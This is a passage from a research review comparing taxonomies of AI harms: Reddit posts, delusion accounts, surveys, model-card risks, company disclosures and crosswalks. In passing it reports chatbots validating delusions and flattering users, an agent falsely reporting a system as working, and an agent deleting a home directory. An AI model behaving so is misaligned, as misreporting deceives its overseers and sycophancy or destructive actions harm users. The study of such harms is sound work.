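The researchers also did not match any MIT subdomain to two larger groups of posts, those about user frustration and those about anxiety over AI. An expert listing the risks of AI might reasonably leave out both badly formatted answers and fear of those risks.

### First-hand and second-hand reports of delusion

The Human Line Project later put a form on its website for people whose mental health had suffered because of chatbot use, and another for their relatives and friends. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses received between August 2025 and February 2026. Brisson was a co-author, but researchers at King's College London did the coding independently. Removing duplicates and responses with too little detail left 185 accounts, 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand.

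Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account. They judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts (55.1%), though the pairs often disagreed and a third rater had to decide. In 50 of those 102 accounts, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious. Of all the accounts, 105 described social isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a job loss. Four second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

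People close to the user gave a very different picture from the users themselves.

| Described in the account | First-hand | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
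| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |

Some of these gaps make sense. A husband can see that his wife has stopped meeting her friends, but he may never see what the chatbot told her. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's own beliefs as mistaken, is hard to report about oneself. Morrin and colleagues add that the second-hand accounts may describe more severe cases. However, hospital admission rates were almost the same, which suggests that severity doesn't explain all of the gaps.

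At least one gap is explained by the form, which had no question for relatives and friends about earlier diagnoses. The 9% in the last row therefore counts only cases where they volunteered the information. The form did have questions for them about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships and whether the person had said the AI was conscious, and it included isolation in a list of harms to tick. These prompts may well have raised the second-hand figures for isolation and for claims that the AI was conscious.

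That list offered 13 harms: hospitalisation, arrest, psychosis, delusions, anxiety, death, addiction, financial loss, divorce, isolation, and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child. Nearly all of them reappear among the items the researchers coded. Loss of custody has its own line in the results even though only five accounts mentioned it. The list had no box for lost sleep or self-harm, so a relative had to think of these unprompted and decide they were worth writing down. People are more likely to tick a listed harm than to add one in an "other" box.

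Morrin and colleagues therefore warn that an outcome may have happened even if an account does not mention it. They describe their results as "preliminary signal detection" and do not use them to estimate how common these harms are or to judge whether chatbots caused them.

### Asking people what could go wrong

The group that coded the 499 news incidents also used its taxonomy of failure modes to find out what the public knows. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 US adults in August and September 2025. They wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 failure modes, and based many of them on reported incidents. Eight experts helped check which failure each scenario illustrated.

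Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only the situation, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and had to suggest what could go wrong. The rest also read about the failure, in this case a recipe containing a cereal with nuts. Both groups then described a possible consequence and judged how likely it was.

When people had to suggest a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. Few mentioned the way developers collect and use data, or their failure to explain a model's limits. Malicious use was also rare in the answers, though it was the most common failure mode in the group's incident study. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures they can see in a model's output but are often unaware of those that come from its design and release.

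That conclusion is plausible, but people can be aware of a problem without mentioning it. Someone who imagines asking a chatbot for nearby places to visit has little reason to think about how its developer gathered the training data. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, and Li and colleagues accept that this may have discouraged people from thinking about misuse. People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often, and one objected that the technology is built on "theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". A taxonomy that draws only on users may miss the harms that led other people to refuse the technology.

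The harms people named depended heavily on the scenario. The nut-allergy scenario and one about a trivia quiz both illustrated a failure of common sense, but participants worried about bodily injury in the first and about false beliefs and lost productivity in the second. Within each scenario, they tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure. Different scenarios would therefore have produced a different list of harms, even with the same failure modes.

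Answers to a more general question differed again. When people explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, before they saw a scenario, 12.8% mentioned job losses, 11.6% environmental harm, and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. The Reddit taxonomy has no category for environmental harm. People evidently know about it but seldom have personal experience of it to post about.

To cover these answers, the researchers also had to add four types of failure and four types of harm to the taxonomy from their incident study. The new harms included lost productivity and being punished at school or work for using AI without permission. Several participants could easily imagine a student failing an assignment for this reason, though such a case would rarely make the news.

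The survey can't show how common this awareness is among Americans. Of the participants, 93% used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people who were already interested in it.

### Annoyance, fear and harm

Nearly half the Reddit posts involve frustration, so counting it as harm has a large effect on the results. Losing an afternoon of work is a small setback to someone's interests, but getting a long-winded answer from a chatbot is hardly one at all.

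Rowe and colleagues kept these posts because they wanted a broad filter that would catch new harms. They regard many of the complaints as matters for ordinary product improvement and a lower priority for policymakers. But the 45% also includes people who were frustrated about something worse, so deleting the whole category would remove information about serious cases too. It is better to record severity separately, as the team did by having the model label how serious each post's author seemed to consider the harm. This makes it possible to set the milder complaints aside, although authors may overstate small problems out of anger or play down large ones out of fear.

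Posts about fear raise a different problem. Someone who lies awake worrying that AI will take their job is already distressed, even if they keep the job. Rowe and colleagues reasonably count that distress as a psychological harm, but it is not evidence that AI has taken anyone's job. Combining the posts about anxiety with those about lost work would confuse job losses that people feared with those that had happened.

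### Who reports, and what they can see

Reddit's users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated, and more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person posting. People who share a forum are also easier to find, so the counts reflect where people gather as much as how many people AI has harmed. Gig workers discuss their pay in subreddits for delivery drivers and data labellers, which helps explain why their treatment is the largest subcategory under bias, with more than six times as many posts as automated hiring. More than half the posts about grief for a companion came from just three subreddits.

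Other people cannot report harm themselves, or cannot do so yet. A relative has to speak for someone who has died, and a person in the middle of a delusion may not think anything is wrong. Michigan Public's article describes James, a man from New York state who spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT from its maker because he believed it was alive. He recognised what had happened only after reading a newspaper story about Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with a similar experience. Until then, James would have had no reason to report harm.

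People may also see the damage without seeing the cause. One job applicant on Reddit spent nearly an hour recording interview answers and received a generic rejection within five minutes. They concluded that an AI must have analysed their expression and tone of voice. That is possible, but they couldn't tell from the speed of the rejection what the software had measured. An applicant who waited two weeks for the same automated decision might never have suspected that AI was involved. With AI agents, even the damage can be hard to see. One user's agent repeatedly reported that a system was connected and working when the agent had never set up part of it.

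User reports are weak evidence about discrimination that appears only when someone compares many decisions, or about data that a company collects without telling anyone. An auditor with access to the decisions or data could find these harms even if no user had complained.

### The case for early warning

Unrepresentative reports can still justify an investigation. Brisson's first ten replies could not show how often chatbot users become seriously ill, but six deaths or hospitalisations were a good reason to find out.

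Posts can also arrive sooner than other evidence. Rowe and colleagues found a surge of grief in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and another in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both were visible in the posts within days. Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026 as agents that could act on a user's computer became widely available. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. An incident database could have included such harms only after a news story or other public report, and a literature review only after a published paper. Running the language model for the whole Reddit study cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat it often.

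The evidence that this would work as a live warning system is less complete. Rowe and colleagues analysed the posts in hindsight, using categories built from all 18 months. They also chose subreddits based on activity in May and June 2026, so forums that were busy with complaints a year earlier but had since gone quiet could be missing. This could exaggerate the growth in complaints. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o after a backlash from users, so the company didn't need a taxonomy to learn that they were upset. Rowe and colleagues leave open whether people's anxieties reliably predict later harms.

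User reports may give a more useful warning when they include dates. Of the 86 accounts on the Human Line Project's form that gave a start date for the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI had acknowledged that an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Comparing regular reports with the dates of model updates might have prompted an earlier investigation. But the timing could also reflect growing use of chatbots, as Morrin and colleagues note, and because the form opened only in August, people may have remembered recent cases better.

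Investigating such a warning usually requires data that users don't have. The form drew 237 responses in about six months. OpenAI, which can examine its own users' conversations, estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Michigan Public notes that this would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported. The estimate does not show how many of them became ill because of the chatbot, and NPR, which produced the Michigan Public report, could not verify the estimate.

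## How independent the taxonomies are of one another

Taxonomies built from published arguments, news incidents and Reddit posts share many topics. Li and colleagues found only one harm in their news incidents that was new to the literature, and the Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. These matches are good evidence that the categories describe something real if the builders worked separately, but much weaker evidence if they read one another's lists.

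### Why agreement can be evidence

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) uses robustness as a criterion for what is real. Something is "robust" if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. A mirage fails this everyday check because it looks like water but nobody can touch or drink it. The individual methods need not be very reliable. If three methods are each wrong one time in five, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together only one time in 125.

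The argument fails if the methods are not independent. Wimsatt's example is IQ testing, where designers chose questions for newer tests by whether the results agreed with older tests. The newer tests would therefore have agreed with the older ones whatever they measured, so their agreement did not show that the tests were valid, even when the questions were entirely different. A harm taxonomy seeded from an older one has a similar problem.

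Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, state the condition in terms of probability. To apply it to harm taxonomies, call a category sound if it marks out a group of harms that any careful builder would find. Two lists that both include the category are independent evidence for it if

P(both include it | sound) = P(first includes it | sound) × P(second includes it | sound)

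and the same equation holds for an unsound category. In other words, for someone who already knew whether the category was sound, seeing it on the first list would be no help in predicting whether it was on the second.

In an invented example, a category has an even chance of being sound. A careful builder working alone includes 80% of sound categories and 20% of unsound ones, so finding the category on that builder's list quadruples the odds that it is sound. How much finding it on a second list changes the odds depends on what the second builder did.

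| Second builder | Odds that the category is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (one list only) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Worked apart from the first | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Read the first list and tested it, keeping 90% of sound categories and 60% of unsound ones | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Copied the first list | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A third independent list would raise the probability to 98%, but thirty copies of the first would leave it at 80%.

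Using different material doesn't guarantee independence. Stegenga and Menon give an example, which they admit is contrived, of a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait is more common among the La Jolla suspects (60% have it, compared with 40% of the others), so each clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together make it less likely.

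A shared source is a more likely problem for harm taxonomies. A shared assumption weakens the evidence from their agreement only if it could well be wrong. If two teams both assume that a broken leg is a harm, the evidence is no weaker, because that assumption is safe. But if both assume that misinformation and malicious use belong in separate categories, their agreement on that boundary is very little evidence that it is right.

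### Who borrowed from whom

Most of the builders say which earlier lists they used. DeepMind's taxonomy appears repeatedly, including a 2023 version that covers generative AI in general.

| Taxonomy | Earlier lists behind it | How the builders used them | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository, domains | DeepMind (2022), with descriptions from the 2021 and 2023 versions | Starting framework | Slattery and colleagues |
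| MIT repository, causes | Yampolskiy (2016) | Starting framework | Slattery and colleagues |
| Generative AI incidents, harms | DeepMind's list for generative AI and AIAAIC's taxonomy | Combined into a first codebook | Li and colleagues |
| Generative AI incidents, failure modes | An earlier taxonomy of AI failures and the MIT taxonomy of causes | Baseline and brainstorming aid | Li and colleagues |
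| Incidents involving children | Shelby and colleagues (2023) and DeepMind (2023) | Source of the main harm categories | Jiao and colleagues |
| MLCommons hazards (2024) | More than 25 taxonomies | Read before and during drafting | Vidgen and colleagues |
| Reddit posts | None for the harm categories | AI Incident Database and OECD categories informed a codebook used earlier in the process | Rowe and colleagues |

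The taxonomies in the first, third and fifth rows all derive from DeepMind's work, so if all three include discrimination or misinformation, that is closer to one observation than to three.

Researchers may also borrow more from earlier work than they report. Jiao and colleagues name two sources for their main categories. But they coded the wider harm in the case of the student handcuffed over a bag of crisps as "erosion of due process", under "human rights and civil liberties", and Li and colleagues use the same names for a harm and its category. Jiao and colleagues say that Li and colleagues' earlier study especially inspired theirs, so they may have borrowed some of its labels too.

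The documents in the MIT repository are not independent of one another either. Of the 65 in the 2025 edition, 20 were narrative reviews and seven were systematic reviews, so at least 27 drew on earlier work, some of which may also be in the repository. The repository also contains the DeepMind and Yampolskiy taxonomies, which Slattery and colleagues used as their starting frameworks. Whenever they added a document, they emailed its authors to ask for others, which tends to find papers by people who know one another's work. Most of the documents mention unfair discrimination, but probably far fewer of their authors identified that risk independently.

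The MLCommons taxonomy has a milder version of the problem. Vidgen and colleagues compared it with 17 others and found similar categories. A company can use that comparison to check whether the list is unusual, but the similarity is weak evidence that the categories are sound, because the group read more than 25 taxonomies and over 50 safety datasets while writing its own. The group also interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the working group, who could have raised harms that the older lists missed.

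A taxonomy built from different material would be a better check. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes one called AIR 2024, whose builders extracted 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Overlap between AIR 2024 and the DeepMind family should be stronger evidence of agreement than overlap within that family, although people who write policies also read research.

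### Whether the Reddit taxonomy is independent

Rowe and colleagues built the Reddit taxonomy without starting from existing categories, using posts by people who had mostly never read a harm taxonomy. It is therefore the best candidate for an independent check on the MIT list, although earlier categories could still have influenced it in several ways.

The same Gemini model did every step, from filtering the posts to arranging the categories. Its training data very probably included DeepMind's papers and many of the works that cite them. A model trained on so much writing about "algorithmic bias" and "privacy violations" may well produce those headings when someone asks it to organise 20,000 concepts.

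Biologists once made a comparable mistake with the mesosome, a supposed new structure they saw inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s using both electron and light microscopes. Most biologists now think the sample preparation created it. Stegenga and Menon point out that the observations had all relied on the same preparation technique. By the mid-1980s, according to Wimsatt, researchers had recipes for producing mesosomes or avoiding them. Researchers could test the Reddit taxonomy in a similar way by repeating the process with other models and prompts, and being suspicious of any category that appeared in only some of the runs.

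The filter could also influence the taxonomy. Rowe and colleagues developed it on 124 posts from 90 subreddits that they had picked because people there discussed AI harms, then refined it on 310 more posts. Their definition of harm was broad, but any definition affects which topics can appear. For example, they excluded posts containing only generic complaints about corporate policies. Some people who think a few AI companies have too much power would write such posts, so the filter may help explain why the taxonomy has no category for power centralization. A filter can therefore create disagreement between taxonomies as well as agreement.

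The codebook's influence is clearer. The model first coded each post for six features, including the type of data and the AI capability involved. It then summarized the post using those codes and extracted concepts from the summary. The codebook's options included "personally identifiable information" and "digital or physical actuation" (roughly, the ability to carry out actions). The finished taxonomy has a subcategory for exposure of "Personally Identifiable Information" and a category called "Digital Actuation Risks". Few people complaining on Reddit would use the phrase "digital actuation". The codes did not list harms, so they probably influenced how the taxonomy named and grouped harms more than which harms it covered.

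The results are some evidence of independence, because the posts evidently affected which topics appeared. If the model had simply reproduced the literature, the taxonomy would probably include environmental harm and would have no category for service outages or for grief over a withdrawn AI companion.

The 13 full matches with the MIT list are therefore reasonable evidence that those topics are real. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Rowe and colleagues chose the MIT list for its inclusion of social and psychological harms, which made a good match with Reddit posts more likely. The matches are poor evidence about the boundaries between topics, since the model drew those boundaries and two researchers compared the lists by name and description.

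### Shared reality, shared ancestry or shared vocabulary

In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach (2015) argues that formulas for probabilistic independence don't capture the kind of diversity scientists want when they repeat a result by different means. He favours an eliminative account, in which a new method is valuable if it can rule out an explanation the earlier methods left open. If two harm taxonomies match, the main explanations are that both describe the same real harms, that one was derived from the other or both from a third, and that their builders use the same words.

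A shared source would explain why taxonomies in the same family match most closely, especially on features that the harms themselves don't require. Scholars use shared copying errors to work out which old manuscripts are related, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. The DeepMind taxonomy mixes several sorting criteria, such as fault and damage. Nothing about AI harm requires that mixture, yet six of the seven MIT domains retain it. The obvious explanation is that the MIT domains derive from the DeepMind taxonomy, and Slattery and colleagues' account of their method confirms this.

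If shared vocabulary explained the agreement between taxonomies, their headings would match better than the cases filed under them. Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, the "jingle-jangle" fallacies, for using one name for different things or different names for the same thing. The public now shares much of the researchers' vocabulary. Someone who posts that a chatbot "hallucinated" has classified the error as an expert would, perhaps after reading the word in a newspaper. Researchers could test whether shared vocabulary produces the agreement by removing the headings and asking both teams to sort the same cases. They could also compare taxonomies written separately in different languages, which the MIT review could not do because it was limited to English.

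The best evidence for shared reality comes from harms that builders had to add to the lists they started with, since those lists cannot explain the additions. When Jiao and colleagues tried their categories on incidents involving children, four kinds of harm did not fit the existing types without losing something important: sexualization, sexual exploitation, addiction or compulsive use, and over-reliance or dependency. Rowe and colleagues, who had no starting list, also ended up with a subcategory for addiction, dependency and over-reliance. One team was coding reports about children and the other was analysing posts by a mostly adult public. (The topic was not entirely new, because DeepMind's taxonomy already covered misplaced trust in chatbots. What the two teams have in common is the decision to give dependency a type of its own.)

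Sexual exploitation of children is a less convincing case of independent agreement. The MIT AI Incident Tracker added it to categories from CSET, and Jiao and colleagues added sexual exploitation to categories from different sources, so neither team inherited it from its starting list. But it is a crime almost everywhere, so both teams could have taken the category from criminal law.

The most striking match involves "overburdening ecosystems", the one harm that Li and colleagues looked for in older lists and did not find. In this harm, AI-generated material overwhelms places meant for human work. The Reddit taxonomy has a similar subcategory, "Unlabelled AI Content Flooding and Slop". The two may differ in whom they treat as the victim, since Li and colleagues were thinking of magazine editors with too many submissions, while Reddit users are more likely to be readers. The match can't come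 from the older lists, since the harm wasn't found there. Shared vocabulary might still explain it, because "slop" was a common word for such material by 2025 and the Reddit study came later.

The topics that the MIT team added to the DeepMind taxonomy, such as system failures, are less informative because they came from other published documents. They show that the DeepMind list was incomplete compared with the wider literature, but they could reflect a second group of papers whose authors also read one another.

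Most additions also come at the lower levels of a taxonomy. Jiao and colleagues report that their main categories largely kept the structure of the older lists, and that they made most of their refinements among the specific types of harm beneath. The broad headings are therefore the most likely to be inherited, yet a typical crosswalk compares those headings. Comparing the specific harms each team added would take longer but provide better evidence.

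### The case for reuse

Teams building a taxonomy have good reason to borrow from earlier ones. Researchers in most fields are expected to build on earlier work, and a team that ignored existing lists would waste months and probably miss something. Slattery and colleagues argue that shared categories let people compare studies and accumulate knowledge, and they cite a joint roadmap in which the United States and the European Union called shared taxonomies essential. Vidgen and colleagues found the existing taxonomies unsuitable for their own tests, but they are working with partners to encourage standard categories where useful.

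Borrowing a category doesn't make it wrong. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacteria into another. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein, and that the protein could have caused the transformation. As Stegenga and Menon note, the six results were not independent, but scientists later accepted the conclusion as true. The DeepMind categories may also be excellent, even if agreement among the taxonomies derived from them is weak evidence of that.

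A team that tests what it borrows from other taxonomies also adds some evidence of its own. Li and colleagues tested what they borrowed on 499 incidents. Both of their main sources treated privacy violations as one specific harm. Li and colleagues expanded this into a whole category, using a separate taxonomy of privacy risks that other researchers had built from 321 incidents.

Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use the 24 MIT subdomains as a checklist, which is sensible advice for a company with no list. But if everyone adopts the same checklist, agreement among its users will no longer be evidence for the categories, and a harm missing from it will be harder to notice. Occasionally commissioning a taxonomy from people who have not seen the standard one would be a cheap precaution against both problems.

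### Several legitimate taxonomies

A more radical objection is that there may be no single correct set of categories to converge on. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher John Dupré defends the pluralist view that the same things can belong to several equally real classifications, and that which one to use depends on the purpose. A botanist groups cucumbers with melons because the plants are related, while a cook groups them with lettuce because both go in a salad. Neither is mistaken, since both groupings depend on facts about cucumbers.

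This view seems to fit harm well. A privacy regulator and a police force can each have good reasons to classify the same deepfake differently. If so, disagreement over boundaries doesn't show that either taxonomy is faulty. Agreement also shows less than it seems to, since two teams may draw the same boundary only because they wanted the categories for the same purpose.

Wimsatt shares some of Dupré's dissatisfaction with tidy pictures of the world, but describes his own position as more conservative. His criterion gives a reason to prefer some categories to others, because a category that is useful for several unrelated purposes is more robust than one that is useful only to its inventor. He recognises that the criterion is hard to apply when researchers can't easily separate what they are studying from the tools they use to study it, and suspects that this is a severe problem in personality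 research, where people have struggled to produce objective scales. Harm categories may be more like personality traits than bacteria in this respect, because deciding that something is a harm involves a judgement about people's interests.

Even under pluralism, a taxonomy can serve its purpose poorly. If a company wants categories that show which team should fix a problem, a category that mixes stolen passwords with badly written answers is a poor one. Builders could also use pluralism to excuse any mismatch by citing a difference in purpose after the fact. They can guard against this by stating the purpose first and predicting which cases it should keep together, so that someone else can check the prediction.

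## Studies that sort several sources into one set of categories

Percentages from two taxonomies are hard to compare because each team counted with its own categories. Some researchers avoid this problem by sorting material from several sources into one set of categories and comparing how much of each source falls into each category. If a category holds 20% of published risks but only 5% of reported incidents, the gap can't be explained by the two sources using different categories.

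Using the same categories for every source lets researchers compare what the sources emphasize, but it can't show whether the people who wrote each source would have chosen those categories. A harm that fits none of the categories is either left out of the results or put in one that doesn't suit it.

Several teams have sorted sources into the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the repository's risks with those that AI committees in 18 US states described in their reports. The committees wrote more about benefits than about risks. They also tended to treat each risk in isolation, whereas academic researchers stressed the social setting in which people use AI.

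### Developers, researchers and incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers see in their own models, the risks researchers list, and the harms that reach the news.

They took the developers' views from model cards, which are short documents describing what a model does and its limitations. In July 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had 461,181 of these cards. Only 64,116 had a section about risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted these mentions and sorted them into the MIT categories.

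Rao and colleagues took researchers' views from the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, using the labels its reviewers had already assigned. For harms, they used GPT-4o to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| MIT category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% for these two categories together | 27% |
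| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

(Rao and colleagues show the researchers' shares for the first two categories only in a chart. The 40% is what remains after subtracting the other five.)

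Rao and colleagues think developers concentrate on failures and bias because building and testing models leads them to notice concrete faults, such as an inability to handle long texts. The headings on the card they fill in may matter as much. In the preprint of *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, the instructions to GPT-4o call the relevant part of a card the "Risks, Bias and Limitations section". Someone filling in a section with that heading will naturally write about bias and limitations, which make up 81% of what the developers wrote.

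Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention to social and environmental harm as foresight, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. But they describe malicious use and misinformation as blind spots for both researchers and developers. They suggest that these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. One developer warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which would do little to help prevent the deepfake scams in the incident database.

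The developers' column also includes copied text. Many people adapt an existing model and reuse its card, so the risks its developer listed can be counted hundreds of times. Removing the copied sections reduces the 37,401 mentions to 3,588. Rao and colleagues kept the copies because papers and news reports also repeat one another, but they counted each news incident once, which gave 869 incidents rather than 4,406 reports. Copying may have made little difference to the largest categories, since Rao and colleagues give the same 44% and 37% when describing their catalogue of unique risks.

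### Shares of a list and shares of events

A category's share of listed risks is a different quantity from its share of reported incidents. Suppose an expert writes a complete list of ten risks. Fraud is one of them, so it makes up 10% of the list. If 60 of the next 100 reported incidents are frauds, the list is still complete. The two shares would roughly match only if the expert had listed fraud 13 or 14 times alongside the nine other risks.

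A category's share of a list depends on how finely the list's author divides each subject, while its share of incidents depends on how often those incidents happen and get reported. Neither share reflects severity, since a small scam and a fatal crash each count once.

"Blind spot" is therefore too strong a term for the researchers' 17% on malicious use. Slattery and colleagues found that 73% of the documents in a later edition of the repository mention it. The term fits developers better, since most of them wrote nothing about any risk, but the 4% alone doesn't prove that they have a blind spot.

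The gap between 17% and 22% may also be partly due to human reviewers sorting the researchers' risks while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it chose the same category as the reviewers 83% of the time. It put 32 risks into malicious use that the reviewers had put elsewhere, which is about 3% of the 967. If GPT-4o had sorted all three sources, the researchers' share might have been as high as 20%. Rao and colleagues point out that many of the disagreements weren't really mistakes, because the risks belong in more than one category. That is a reasonable defence of GPT-4o, but it also means that a gap of a few points between two sources is weak evidence of different priorities.

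The categories' shares of incidents also change over time. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same categories to the same database. In it, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. The tracker's figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, roughly 350 more than Rao and colleagues had. If 57% of the additional incidents were malicious, the overall share would have risen from their 22% to about 32%, so newer cases probably explain most of the gap between 22% and 35%.

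In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from news reports, 18% of incidents fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 12% under fraud. Rao and colleagues counted almost no incidents under cyberattacks and weapons, because fraud (15%) and disinformation (7%) account for nearly all their malicious incidents. Both teams used the MIT subdomains, so the difference must come from which stories they collected, when they collected them, and how they applied the definitions.

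### What happens when a category is missing

Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks into the six areas of DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy. The area closest to MIT's "discrimination and toxicity" is "representation and toxicity". It holds more than 62% of the developers' risks, compared with 44% for the MIT category.

GPT-4o sorted the same developers' risks both times, but the DeepMind scheme has no area for system failures, which make up 37% of those risks under the MIT scheme. GPT-4o had to choose exactly one of the six DeepMind areas and could not answer "none of these". Rao and colleagues explain that some risks without a clear fit ended up under representation and toxicity. If everything in MIT's discrimination category stayed in the corresponding DeepMind area, the extra 18 percentage points there equal about half of the system failures.

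Under the MIT scheme, bias leads technical failure by only seven points, but a reader who saw only the results under the DeepMind scheme would conclude that developers worry about bias far more than anything else. Rao and colleagues therefore report most of their results under the MIT scheme.

The same thing may have happened when Velázquez and colleagues sorted incidents with DeepMind's taxonomy and found many harms under autonomy and under representation and toxicity. Some of the incidents presumably involved systems that simply broke down, and the researchers had to assign those to one of the taxonomy's categories.

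A "no suitable category" option would have prevented the false impression. It would also have helped test the scheme, since a large number of unplaced risks would show that something was missing.

### Matching each incident to a warning

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses the 24 MIT subdomains to match AI incidents with company disclosures, rather than to compare each category's share across sources. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For each of 1,901 AI incidents, the team checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing.

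In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk, so the team counted the incident as covered. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet had no matching disclosure before or afterwards, so the team counted this incident as missed.

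Companies had missed 50% of the incidents and covered 44.5%. An incident counted as covered if the company's latest filings mentioned that type of risk at all, however briefly, so a short list of risks can still score well. The result therefore measures omission better than a comparison of percentages does.

The result still depends on how broad the categories are. The share of missed incidents falls to 42% when MIT's seven domains are used instead of its 24 subdomains, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counts as a match. About half of the missed incidents therefore involve companies that had disclosed a different type of AI harm.

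Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to the company and leave out harms to other people. This is roughly what one would expect, since the law requires companies to report risks that investors face.

### A crosswalk by the taxonomy's own builders

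Researchers can also compare taxonomies directly by looking for each category of one taxonomy in the others. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a new taxonomy of the risks of AI agents at work.

In one study, researchers gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 job tasks from a US government database and asked what could go wrong if an AI agent did each task or helped a person do it. The model produced 8,356 scenarios, and the researchers added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from an earlier study of agents. They started from Li and colleagues' taxonomy of generative AI incidents and added categories for scenarios that did not fit. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

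The team then looked for each of the 15 categories in ten existing classifications, including those of CSET, Shelby and colleagues and the MIT repository, and recorded a full match, a partial match or none. Discrimination had a full match in nine of the ten, physical risks and risks to society in seven each, and psychological and social risks in six. No classification fully matched "operational failures" or "strategic failures", and most did not mention them. "Erroneous actions", in which an agent misreads a situation or gives bad advice, had only two full matches, although it was the largest category in the team's scenarios (30.6%).

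"Manipulative behaviour" by agents also had only two full matches, one of them in the MIT repository. La Malfa and colleagues describe both sources as built specifically for AI agents, but the MIT repository covers AI in general. Its match therefore counts against their conclusion that only specialist lists include this risk.

The crosswalk is useful for finding possible gaps, but it doesn't compare the taxonomies fairly. Like Abercrombie and colleagues' table, it uses its builders' own categories as rows, so their taxonomy would score 15 out of 15 whatever it left out. The builders also decided what separates a partial match from a full one. Some of the gaps reflect a difference in purpose, because operational and strategic failures mainly harm the employer, while most of the older lists were meant to describe harm to people and society.

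Rowe and colleagues did the reverse, using the MIT subdomains as rows, and found topics missing from their own taxonomy. Doing both comparisons would show what each taxonomy lacks. Ideally, people who built neither taxonomy would make the judgements.

La Malfa and colleagues also asked 26 workers to sort five scenarios each, using the new taxonomy, Li and colleagues' taxonomy and the MIT domains in turn. The workers could answer "no good fit", but they found a suitable category for 127 of the 130 scenarios in the new taxonomy, 125 in Li and colleagues' and 126 in MIT's. The gaps in the crosswalk therefore seldom left workers without a suitable category.

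The boundaries between categories made more difference than the topics covered. With the MIT list, 52% of choices went to one domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues excluded the MIT list from their direct comparison because they thought this catch-all made the list seem easier to use than it was. In that comparison, workers found the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than Li and colleagues' (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7), but it had an advantage because most of the scenarios came from the same kind of prompt that had shaped it.

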